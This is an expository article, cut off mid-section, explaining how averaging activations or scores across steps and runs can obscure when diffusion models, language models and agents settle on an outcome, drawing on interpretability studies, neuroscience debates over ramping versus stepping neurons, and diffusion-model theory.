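# How averaging over a model's computation hides when a decision is made

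## Background: computations that unfold in steps

Most current AI models build an output over many steps. An image generator gradually removes noise from a picture, a language model writes one fragment of a word at a time, and an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as a browser or a payment service) takes one action after another. At some point during a run, which is one execution of a model from input to final output, the outcome becomes settled. Researchers who study or monitor these models want to know when this happens, but many of their methods average over the steps of a run or over many runs, which can hide the timing.

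Halfway through generation, an image generator's picture is a vague shape under heavy noise. If several copies of that picture are each completed with fresh random noise, some end as horses and others as trucks. Copies made somewhat later all end as horses. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) reports this kind of experiment on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The choice between vehicle and animal was fixed first, and the exact class was fixed only after the noise had fallen to about half its level at that first choice.

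### Four kinds of step

The generator in this example is a diffusion model. Its developers take clean images, add random noise and train a network to guess the clean image from the noisy one. The noisy image is $x_\sigma = x_0 + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise, runs the network to get a guess, moves the picture a little way towards that guess, lowers $\sigma$ and repeats. Khilar's main set-up used 256 such passes through one network, from $\sigma = 80$ down to 0.05, with a little fresh noise mixed in each time. High noise levels therefore come early in the run. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as refining coarse structure into fine detail. Early guesses are blurry because the network's guess approximates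 the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. While horse and truck both remain possible, the guess contains something of each.

Language models are mostly transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token it carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads that list and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update as

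$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens to produce $h'_\ell$, which the MLP term, a small network, then transforms. Each layer only adds to the state, so the state after any layer is the input plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, has 28 layers and represents each token's state with 3,584 numbers. After the last layer, the model assigns a score to every possible next token, a program picks one, and all the layers run again with that token included.

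A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A step in the trace can be a token or a sentence. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at successive sentences to see what answer the model would give. The model typically made some passing guesses and then settled on a stable answer, often well before the trace ended.

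An agent also interacts with an environment outside the model. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) defines this process as a loop in which, at each step, the model generates a thought and then an action, and the environment returns an observation. All three go into the context for the next step. The loop stops when the agent has an answer or reaches its step limit, and the whole sequence is called an episode.

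These kinds of step nest inside one another. One step of an agent may contain a reasoning trace, the trace consists of tokens, and generating each token takes a full pass through the layers. Anyone asking when the model decided therefore has to specify which kind of step they are counting.

### Looking at the internal state

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from activations. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of an agent that browses websites and sometimes tries to use a button or search box that does not exist. The probe could predict this error with an AUC of 0.80 before the agent had written the first token of its action. An AUC of 0.80 means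 the probe would rate a randomly chosen bad action as more likely to be an error than a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained, without labelled examples, to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of components, using only a few at a time. Many of these components, called features, match something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone of voice. Barez and colleagues warn that many features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour. Similarly, a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A readout is any method that turns an internal state into a prediction. One example is the logit lens, which converts the state at an intermediate layer directly into next-token scores.

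### Decodable, stable, fixed, executed

Researchers use the word "decision" for at least four different events.

An outcome is decodable once some readout can recover it from the internal state. This is a weak condition, and it is easy to read too much into it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave language models puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the token just before the model named a wrong candidate. With Qwen3.5-4B, a probe trained to predict the next name was right 97% of the time. A probe of the same design, trained to predict the final answer from the same states, was right 22% of the time, against 19% for guessing. Accuracy on the final answer rose only late, from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion to 86% one token before. So a probe that seems to have found a decision may have found the next word.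 On multiple-choice exam questions with Qwen3-8B, however, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. The model, task and probe all differed between the two experiments, so they could not say what caused the reversal.

An outcome is stable once the model's current preference stops changing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure this without a probe. For a yes-or-no question, they compute the model's log-probability of "yes" minus its log-probability of "no" at every token. The commitment time is the first token at which three conditions hold: the model favours the answer it will eventually give, the margin is at least 2 (about 88% confidence), and the preference doesn't flip again before the answer appears. On short arithmetic questions, such as whether four numbers have an even sum, Qwen3-4B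 reached this point on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was readable in the text. This could also happen when the verdict was wrong, because the measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

A different test gives a much later time. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on four- and six-digit arithmetic with three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B. The experimenters used forced answering, which means cutting each reasoning trace at many points and making the model answer immediately. Many of the models could give the right answer before any working. Accuracy then fell sharply and recovered only near the end of the trace. Halfway through, at most 19% of runs in any condition had reached a point from which every later forced answer was correct. At 80% of the way through,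 the figure was at most 44%.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different tasks and use different definitions of stability. Zhang and colleagues compare two complete verdicts, while forcing an answer in the middle of a long sum can draw out an intermediate figure even if the information for the final one is still present. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of models that reason in internal vectors instead of text, also distinguishes whether an answer is available from whether it is stable. Both tests of stability can be applied only after the run is over, since a preference could flip again before then.

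An outcome is fixed once no likely continuation leads to a different one. A preference that never flips in one run might still have flipped with different random draws, so the natural test is to restart the computation from an intermediate state. Khilar counts an image's class as decided at a given noise level if at least 11 of 12 restarts from that level end in the same class as the original, and the same holds at every lower level. The share of restarts that end in a given class estimates the committor, which is the probability of reaching that outcome from that state.

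Calling an outcome "fixed" is meaningful only relative to a source of chance. Some diffusion samplers add no fresh noise, so the starting noise already determines the picture. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a language model that always takes the top-scoring token will reproduce the same ending when restarted anywhere along its own path, and that this is no evidence of early commitment.

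*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a guessing game whose outcome can remain open until the end. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "DONE". Several turns later the user asks for the number, and the model says 7. If the game is repeated with randomness turned off until that last reply and on for the reply itself, different games can produce different numbers. But every game was in the same state until then, so none can have held a different secret number from the others. The 7 was determined only when the program sampled that token. A model's later report of a choice is therefore poor evidence that it made the choice earlier.

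Experiments that change a model's internal state are harder to interpret. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes recovered the final answer before the reasoning began, and shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's answer. This is good evidence that the direction causally affects the answer, but it leaves open whether the answer was already fixed, because the shift is an outside intervention and not one of the model's ordinary continuations.

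An action is executed when it takes effect in the world. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) split an agent's state into its context and the world. A program can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly roll back the world. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting the file undoes it exactly. They call booking a ticket compensable, because the agent can cancel it for a fee. Settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction, so its downsides include the path it sets the agent on.

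### One invented run

Suppose an agent has to choose between a train and a flight to get someone to a meeting in another city. After each step, an experimenter applies a probe trained on past runs, asks a copy of the agent which option it favours, and restarts the run 20 times. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | Probe predicts | Copy answers | Restarts ending in a flight |
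|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and the calendar | no better than chance | train | 10 of 20 |
| 2 | Opens the train timetable | flight | train | 14 of 20 |
| 3 | Compares train fares | flight | train | 14 of 20 |
| 4 | Notices that the last day train arrives too late | flight | flight | 16 of 20 |
| 5 | Looks up flights | flight | flight | 16 of 20 |
| 6 | Checks the night train, which is sold out | flight | flight | 20 of 20 |
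| 7 | Fills in the passenger's details | flight | flight | 20 of 20 |
| 8 | Pays for the flight | flight | flight | 20 of 20 |

The probe can decode the flight as early as step 2, because the timetable already contains the awkward arrival time and the probe has learned what tends to follow. It can't be very reliable at that point, since 6 of the 20 restarts still end on a train. The agent's preference is stable from step 4, but the outcome isn't fixed until step 6, because a free berth on the night train could have changed it before then. The agent books the flight at step 8.

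This order isn't guaranteed. If a strike had cancelled every train, all 20 restarts would end in a flight from step 1, but the copy would keep answering "train" until it read about the strike. A hastier agent might buy a refundable ticket at step 3 and later choose differently. Execution would then come before the outcome of the run was either stable or fixed.

### Two kinds of average

An average within a run takes the steps of a single run and returns one number or one vector. For the travel agent it could be the mean of the activations over all eight steps. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give the clearest case for doing this. An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a set of active features for every token, so a long conversation yields more than anyone can inspect. They average the activations over a whole turn,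 meaning one message from the user or the assistant,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and $|T|$ is the number of tokens in the turn. They then train the autoencoder on $\bar{x}$. Every turn now gets the same number of features, about 128, whatever its length. The training data shrink as well, from 266 million tokens to about 1.6 million turns.

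Besides being efficient, averaging preserves information that runs through a whole message, such as its topic or tone. Much of a token's activation concerns that token and the one after it, and this detail largely cancels in the mean. Der and colleagues compare the mean to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes in a signal and removes fast ones. In one of their examples, an assistant wrongly states that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a digit 9. The averaged features included one for confidently stated numerical errors, whereas the token-by-token features included ones for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake. They picked this example by hand to show the contrast, but a language model also rated the averaged features as better descriptions of a turn. Averaging loses whatever distinguishes one token from the next, and Der and colleagues note that models do not always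 spread information evenly across tokens. For instance, a full stop can hold a summary of the sentence before it.

Averaging across runs keeps the steps separate but combines the runs. One reason to do this is again to reduce noise. In the Olmo-3 arithmetic experiment, cutting one trace at one point gives an answer that is either right or wrong, and only the mean over 20 to 40 traces gives a usable curve. Another reason is to save computation. Khilar needed 46,080 restarts to follow 320 images one by one. It takes far less computation to take many images at the same noise level, score each for how much it resembles a cat or a dog, and look for the level at which the scores split into two groups. That population measure put pairs of classes in nearly the same order as the restarts did, but the timing it gave depended on the scale chosen for the scores.

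Averaging across runs also requires a rule for matching their steps. Steps with noise levels can be matched by noise level, but reasoning traces differ in length, so the arithmetic experiment matched them at each tenth of their length. The mean at the halfway mark can therefore combine traces whose answer settled much earlier with traces whose answer is still changing.

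## What an average does to a sudden change

Suppose four runs have ten steps each, and each run's score is 0 until its outcome settles and 1 from then on. The outcomes settle at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
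| Run D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each run makes its whole change between one step and the next. The mean instead rises in four jumps of 0.25, and it stays at 0.5 for two steps even though no run ever scores 0.5. With thousands of runs and finer steps, the jumps would merge into a smooth curve, and someone who saw only that curve could easily conclude that each run changes gradually.

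### Switches at different times

Write $T_i$ for the step at which run $i$ settles. The mean over $n$ runs at step $t$ is then

$$\bar{y}(t) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } T_i \le t}{n}.$$

This is the cumulative distribution of commitment times, meaning the share of runs that have settled by step $t$. Its slope depends on how much the commitment times differ between runs, not on how quickly any single run changes. If a researcher already knows that every run switches abruptly, the steep parts of the mean curve show when many runs settle. But four identical runs that each rose gradually from 0 to 1 along that same staircase would produce the same mean.

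The variance across individual runs distinguishes the two cases, at least when the scores have no noise. At step 4, two switching runs score 0 and two score 1, giving a variance of 0.25, while the creeping runs all score 0.5 and have zero variance. (In general, scores that are all 0 or 1 have a variance of $p(1-p)$ when their mean is $p$.) Noise in real scores adds variance too.

A related mistake is to average the commitment times first and then draw a single curve. The four runs settle at step 5 on average, but a run that jumps at step 5 looks nothing like the mean. Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre (2026), in *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models*, work through a medical case. After patients with HIV start treatment, the amount of virus in their blood falls fast and then levels off, and the bend comes at a different time for each patient.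 If the slope is $\beta_1$ before the bend and $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ after it, the average slope across patients is

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2 F(t),$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of patients who have passed their bend and the $\beta$s are now averages. This simple form assumes sharp bends, and slopes that don't depend on when the bend comes. In data on 46 patients, rough individual fits put the bend anywhere from 0.25 to 2.45 months after the start, with a median of 0.60. A curve drawn for the "typical" patient began to flatten while the population mean was still falling, because some patients had not yet reached their bend.

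Psychologists met the same problem with learning curves. A curve averaged over many learners usually rises quickly and then flattens. In 1956 William Estes warned, in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data*, that the shape of such a curve does not reveal the shapes of the individual curves behind it. He still thought averages were useful, because a theory of individual learning also predicts the shape of the group average, and researchers can test that prediction.

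Individual learners often improve in stages. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) describes plateaus in which a learner has mastered a strategy that works but isn't the best one. But *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that averaging over different learners or skills can also create a plateau, so a plateau in a group curve is not safe evidence of such a stage. If half the learners switch at step 2 and the other half at step 8, the mean rises to 0.5, stays there until step 8 and then rises again, even though no learner paused halfway.

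A sharp rise in the mean is much harder to produce without sharp rises in individual runs. Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1 and the mean goes from 0.05 to 0.95 in a single step. The average change is 0.9 and no run can change by more than 1, so at least 80% of the runs must have risen by half or more at that step. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) has a real example from training a neural network, where accuracy stayed low for a long stretch and then rose sharply. The network could have learned one group of examples after another, so the experimenters measured accuracy on 200 groups separately. None of the groups had accuracy above 80% at half the transition time, and 99% of them did at one and a half times the transition time. The groups switched at roughly the same time, though not at a single instant. In one setting, the change took from about training step 1,400 to step 2,400.

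For AI models, this means that a gradual curve of average accuracy, like those researchers get from forced answering, can come from either sudden or gradual commitment in single runs.

### Strength, duration and noise

Averaging over the steps within a single run hides how strong a signal was, how long it lasted and when it occurred. A run that scores 0 for seven steps and 1.0 for its last three has a mean of 0.3, and so does a run that scores 0.3 throughout. In general, a score of $h$ that lasts for $w$ of $N$ steps contributes $hw/N$ to the mean, so a strong, brief signal and a weak, long one can produce the same average. The first run would also have the same mean if its three high scores came at the start, when there might still be time to intervene.

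With vectors, the mean can end up pointing in a direction that none of the steps had. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, study this in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They take $k$ sentence vectors of length 1 and let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the average cosine distance between two sentences, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The average distance between the mean vector and the sentences is then exactly

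$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}.$$

When the vectors for ten sentences point the same way, averaging them loses nothing, since both distances are 0. When the vectors are at right angles to one another, the mean resembles each only weakly, at a distance of $1 - \sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.68. The pattern roughly held in a real model that read ten sentences as one text. Across groups of similar and dissimilar sentences, the two distances had a rank correlation of 0.88.

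A decision point may look more like nine similar steps and one odd one. If nine vectors are identical and the tenth is at right angles to them, the mean has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the nine and 0.11 with the tenth. The formula then gives an average distance of only 0.09, so $C_{\text{mean}}$, itself an average, hides the odd step.

Averaging can still be useful because it reduces noise. If a run has 100 steps and each step's score includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean score has a standard error of 0.1.

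| Signal added to the noise | Shift in the mean | Shift in standard errors | Typical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | about 2.5 |
| 5 at one step | 0.05 | 0.5 | about 5 |
| 0.3 at every step | 0.3 | 3 | about 2.8 |

A score of 5 at a single step moves the mean by half a standard error, which is too little to notice, but it is obvious in the maximum. A score of 0.3 at every step moves the mean by three standard errors, while the maximum goes up by only 0.3, less than it normally varies from one run to another. A signal of height $h$ that lasts for $w$ of the $N$ steps shifts the mean by $hw/\sqrt{N}$ standard errors, so duration counts as much as height. Someone who knew in advance which $w$ steps carried the signal could average over only those and get a shift of $h\sqrt{w}$ standard errors. That would detect both kinds of signal, but the timing is usually what they are trying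 to find out. Anyone who has to turn a probe's scores over a long conversation into one alarm faces the same trade-off.

As with forced answers, some curves exist only in the average. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) analyses a model in which a single run is only a string of right and wrong answers. An experimenter would need many more than 100 runs to see an error rate of 1% clearly. If errors fall slowly, also averaging over time reduces the variance without changing the rate of decline.

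The maximum is the natural choice when information appears and may later fade. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same few layers repeatedly. The task was to follow a chain of up to 14 links from one entity to the next. Using the logit lens, they could read each intermediate entity at its own position in the input, with peak probabilities of about 0.9 or more. The readout could weaken after its peak, so they reported the maximum over iterations. A mean would have averaged the peak with all the iterations before the model had worked out that entity.

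### Opposite signs and peaks

If half of the runs jump from 0 to +1 and the other half from 0 to −1, the mean stays at 0 throughout. When the travel agent chooses between a train and a flight, a score that is positive for flights and negative for trains could average to zero even though every run reached a firm choice. Averaging each outcome's runs separately solves this if the outcome determines the sign. Averaging absolute values also prevents cancellation, but the noise no longer cancels either. Pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an average absolute value of about 0.8.

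It also matters whether we average the runs before or after finding the peak. If each of the four runs has a brief pulse of height 1 instead of a lasting switch, at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8 respectively, the mean curve never rises above 0.25, but the average of the four peaks is 1. The peak of the mean can never exceed the mean of the peaks, and the gap grows as the timing varies more. But taking each run's peak first is also biased, because every run has a highest point even when it contains no signal. In the 100-step example, the average peak of pure noise is 2.5, so an average peak is only meaningful when compared with that baseline.

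Averaging the times at which runs settle causes a similar problem. If three runs settle at steps 2, 2 and 8, the mean curve is steepest at step 2, but the average settling time is step 4, when no run settles. A claim that "the decision happens at layer 20" could be based on either calculation.

### Aligning runs to the event

Every average across runs depends on which moment counts as time zero. Neuroscientists, who call a run a trial, usually choose an outside event, such as the moment when a picture starts to move. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023) define the trial average as the mean at the same time relative to such an event. They note that it suppresses whatever varies independently from trial to trial, which may be the interesting part of a difficult decision.

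The alternative is to shift each run so that its own switch falls at time zero:

$$\bar{y}_{\text{event}}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i(T_i + s).$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of run $i$ and $s$ counts steps before or after the switch. The four runs from the table now line up, so their mean jumps from 0 to 1 in one step. The times $T_i$ are also useful. For example, the review *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* describes monkeys that had to compare two vibrations. On harder trials, activity in brain areas that plan movement took longer to switch to a new state.

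The danger is that somebody has to find the switches, and a search for jumps will find jumps. Consider a random walk of 100 steps in which each step adds a fresh random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No moment in this process is special. Now find the largest upward move in each of many such walks, align the walks to it and average. The largest of 100 such numbers is about 2.5 on average, and the other 99 average only about −0.025 each. The aligned mean is therefore nearly flat, leaps by 2.5 and is nearly flat again. It looks just like a commitment, and the alignment alone produced it. (If the noise doesn't accumulate from step to step, the result is a dip followed by a spike.)

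A researcher can guard against this artefact by running the same procedure on simulated data without any switches, or by finding the switch in one set of measurements and looking for its effects in another. Shuffling the switch times among the runs shows what the average looks like when the times are unrelated to the data, but it doesn't catch the artefact, because the average of random walks would be flat with shuffled times and would still jump with the original ones.

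### Ramps or steps in neurons

Neuroscientists have argued about this for over a decade. In the experiments, a macaque watches a cloud of moving dots, judges which way most of them are going and reports its choice by looking at one of two targets. On average, many neurons in a part of the brain called the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fire faster and faster before the macaque chooses one target, and more and more slowly before it chooses the other. The standard interpretation was that each neuron tracks the evidence as it accumulates. Theorists model this accumulation as a random walk with drift that stops when it reaches a bound.

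Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, proposed that the ramp was an average of steps at different times. They fitted two models to individual trials from 40 neurons whose average firing rates ramped. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts randomly towards an upper bound. In the stepping model, it jumps once, at a random time, to a high or a low rate. When they aligned the trials to the inferred jumps, the firing rate was flat before and after. At first the size of the jump seemed to depend on the strength of the dots' motion, but this was the problem of opposite signs, because stronger motion changed the proportion of upward and downward jumps. The dependence disappeared once they sorted the trials by direction.

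Latimer and colleagues knew that such plots could not rule out ramping. Their main evidence was a statistical comparison that weighs each model's fit against its complexity, and it favoured stepping for 31 of the 40 neurons. The stepping model also better predicted how much firing varied between trials.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected to that paper in a technical comment in *Science*. They argued that if each neuron jumps when the monkey decides, aligning trials to the end of the decision should reveal the jump. It didn't in experiments where monkeys answered as soon as they were ready. On slow trials, the neurons did not wait in a neutral state until the end. When the evidence came as a sequence of separate shapes, neurons changed their firing by a graded amount after each one. Shadlen and colleagues also thought the comparison between the stepping and ramping models was unfair.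 The monkeys probably used only 70 to 300 milliseconds of a display that lasted 500 to 1,000. The stepping model could place its jump anywhere in that period, while the ramping model had to start at a fixed time.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, then found a more specific fault in the ramping model. It had an upper bound but no lower one, so on trials that went against a neuron's preferred target, its predicted firing rate fell almost to zero. Real neurons level off at around 10 spikes per second, so every late spike counted heavily against the model. To test this, they simulated data from the ramping model itself, and the comparison correctly identified ramping in all but one of the data sets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second, the comparison strongly favoured stepping, although the data still contained no steps.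 They also attributed the ramping model's poor predictions of variability to the missing lower bound. So variance, which works well for clean switches, can also mislead if the gradual model is badly specified.

A later reanalysis did not clearly favor either model. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and a more flexible link to the firing rate. It then accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model did. For many of those neurons, however, the fitted random walk was so erratic that "ramp" was a somewhat loose description.

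Better recordings let researchers look at single decisions more directly. Steinemann and colleagues recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined them into one weighted sum per trial. On a single trial this signal meandered rather than rising steadily or jumping once. Its spread across trials grew much as it would in a random walk with drift, and its correlation over time was also close to that of such a walk. This is good evidence about the population, but the signal is still an average over neurons. Latimer and colleagues had already pointed out that neurons stepping at different moments within one trial could add up to a ramp.

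The answer may also depend on which choice the animal makes. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues studied monkeys that judged the main colour of a red and green checkerboard (*The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, 2025). The researchers inferred a landscape of forces acting on the decision, without fixing its shape beforehand. The path to the correct choice was a smooth slope, but the path to the wrong choice crossed a barrier. If AI models behave similarly, pooling correct and incorrect runs could combine two different kinds of commitment.

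*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to time single decisions. Rats heard clicks from the left and the right for up to a second and earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at once and fitted a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound. The rat then commits to a choice, and the neurons change how they respond. The researchers accepted an estimated commitment time only if the probability that the bound had been reached was at least 80% under the model, which happened in about 35% of trials.

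A rat that has committed to a choice should ignore later clicks. The influence of clicks on the choice did drop abruptly to zero when trials were aligned to the inferred time of commitment, but it changed only smoothly when the same data were aligned to the start of the sound. This is much stronger evidence than a jump in the same activity that was used to define it. The check isn't fully independent, though, because the model inferred the time from the clicks and the rat's choice as well as the neural activity, and it assumes that clicks after the bound have no effect. A more flexible model that was not given the choices provides some separate support. It also showed an early phase in which clicks drove the activity and a later one in which they had little effect.

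Luo and colleagues' model could also resolve the old dispute. It gives each neuron one response strength before commitment and another after it. Neurons with similar strengths in both phases ramped up and levelled off, while those that responded more strongly after commitment showed something close to a step. Both kinds took part in the same decisions. The outputs of two probes trained on one AI model could differ in the same way, with one rising gradually and the other jumping, even if the run contains only one commitment.

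## Theory: why generation can have short decisive windows

A generator with only two possible outputs is simple enough to solve exactly. Even in this case, a single run can lean clearly towards one output while the population of runs still looks undivided.

### Two points and some noise

Suppose the training data are the numbers +1 and −1, equally often, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ turns each of them into a noisy value $x$. The density of $x$ is the sum of two bell curves:

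$$p_\sigma(x) \propto e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Under strong noise the curves overlap so much that their sum has a single hump at 0. The second derivative of $\log p_\sigma$ at 0 is $(1-\sigma^2)/\sigma^4$, which is negative (a peak) while $\sigma$ is above 1 and positive (a dip) once $\sigma$ falls below 1. So the hump splits in two at $\sigma = 1$.

For a single value $x$, Bayes' rule compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

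$$P(+1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x/\sigma^2}} = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{2x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

As Khilar points out, for a perfect model this probability is also the committor, the share of restarts from $x$ that would end at +1.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Population | Chance of ending at +1 from $x = 1$ | Chance that two restarts from the same value agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one hump | 0.62 | 0.60 |
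| 1 | about to split | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | two humps | above 0.999 | 0.97 |

The last column averages over all the values of $x$ that occur at that noise level.

Single runs start to commit before the population splits into two humps, and they are not all fully committed when it does. At $\sigma = 2$ the population still has one hump, but a run at $x = 1$ already has a 62% chance of ending at +1. A run at $x = 4$ has an 88% chance, and about 7% of runs are at least that far from 0 in either direction. At $\sigma = 1$, when the humps begin to separate, two restarts from the same value still end on different sides 22% of the time.

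The average committor is even less informative. Opposite outcomes cancel, so it stays at 0.5 at every noise level.

Chertkov (2026), in *How Path Integral Diffusion Decides a Finite Spin Glass*, calculates how much information a noisy value carries about its endpoint. This amount rises from 10% to 90% of its final value while the signal-to-noise ratio, here $1/\sigma^2$, grows about 25-fold. For points at ±1, $\sigma$ falls from about 2.6 to 0.52 during this rise. On a schedule from $\sigma = 80$ to 0.05 with steps evenly spaced in $\log \sigma$, the window would be short, taking slightly more than a fifth of the run.

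### Symmetry breaking and speciation

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, studied the same two-point data and described denoising as the motion of a particle in a landscape that changes shape. Early on, the landscape has one valley, at 0, and the particle keeps rolling back to it when random noise pushes it away. After a critical time, the centre becomes a ridge with a valley on each side, and a small random push near the ridge grows until the particle is in one of the valleys. The landscape is still symmetric between +1 and −1, but each particle ends at only one of them, so the symmetry is visible only across many runs. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking.

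Their critical time differs slightly from the time at which the humps split. In their version of the process, the data shrink as noise comes in, so the sampler has to stretch them again as it removes the noise. This outward push makes the centre unstable when the noise is still about 1.19 times the signal, whereas the humps split at 1.0 times. Lu and Tang (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*. They define the transition by the curvature of the log-density, while earlier work defined it by the points where the sampler's average motion vanishes. Even for two-point data, then, the time of the decision depends on how it is defined.

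Raya and Ambrogioni also tested trained image models on five datasets. They skipped more and more of the early steps in the sampler's usual 1,000, starting from plain Gaussian noise each time. They measured image quality with FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real images. Quality hardly changed at first, then fell sharply as they skipped more steps. The small initial change is good evidence that the earliest steps matter little for the final distribution. The sharp fall is weaker evidence for a critical time, because plain noise becomes a worse substitute for a half-finished image the later the run starts. FID also describes a large set of images, so it can't show when any one of them became settled.

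Real images have thousands of dimensions. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, analysed two clusters of data in $d$ dimensions and called the moment when a run commits to one of them speciation. Their process multiplies the clean data by $e^{-t}$ while adding noise, so a large $t$ belongs to the beginning of generation. The speciation time $t_S$ satisfies

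$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S} = 1,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. When $\Lambda$ is large, this is roughly the point at which $\sigma = \sqrt{\Lambda}$. In other words, a run finds its class when the noise has fallen to the size of the data's own spread in that direction. The formula assumes that the direction of greatest variance is also the one that separates the classes.

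To check it, Biroli and colleagues stopped runs at various times, continued two copies of each with independent noise, and counted how often both copies ended in the same cluster. At speciation, they did so about 77.5% of the time. This matches the 0.78 in the table because, on the line between the two cluster centres, their problem reduces to the two-point example at $\sigma = 1$.

They also showed that the transition becomes perfectly sharp as the number of dimensions $d$ goes to infinity, but only when time is measured as $t/t_S$, where $t_S$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln d$ in their example. The window itself does not shrink, since Chertkov's 25-fold rise in signal-to-noise ratio takes about 1.6 units of $t$ for any $d$. For data with 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, $t_S$ would be 4.0 and the window would still be 40% as long as $t_S$. Plotted against $\log \sigma$,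 the curve of agreement only moves sideways as $d$ grows. Chertkov therefore calls the transition a crossover and not a phase transition.

Later in the run, an exact model would commit a second time, to a single training image, which Biroli and colleagues call collapse. An exact model could avoid this only if the number of training images grew exponentially with the dimension. Trained networks usually avoid it because they learn a smoother approximation of the data. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same sequence of speciation and collapse for models that generate discrete symbols.

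### Unequal and nested classes

Two equally common points split symmetrically, but real classes seldom do. Let $m$ measure how far a noisy picture leans towards one of two classes. Near the split, Khilar approximates the slope of the log-density along $m$ by

$$f(m) \approx h + a\,m - b\,m^3.$$

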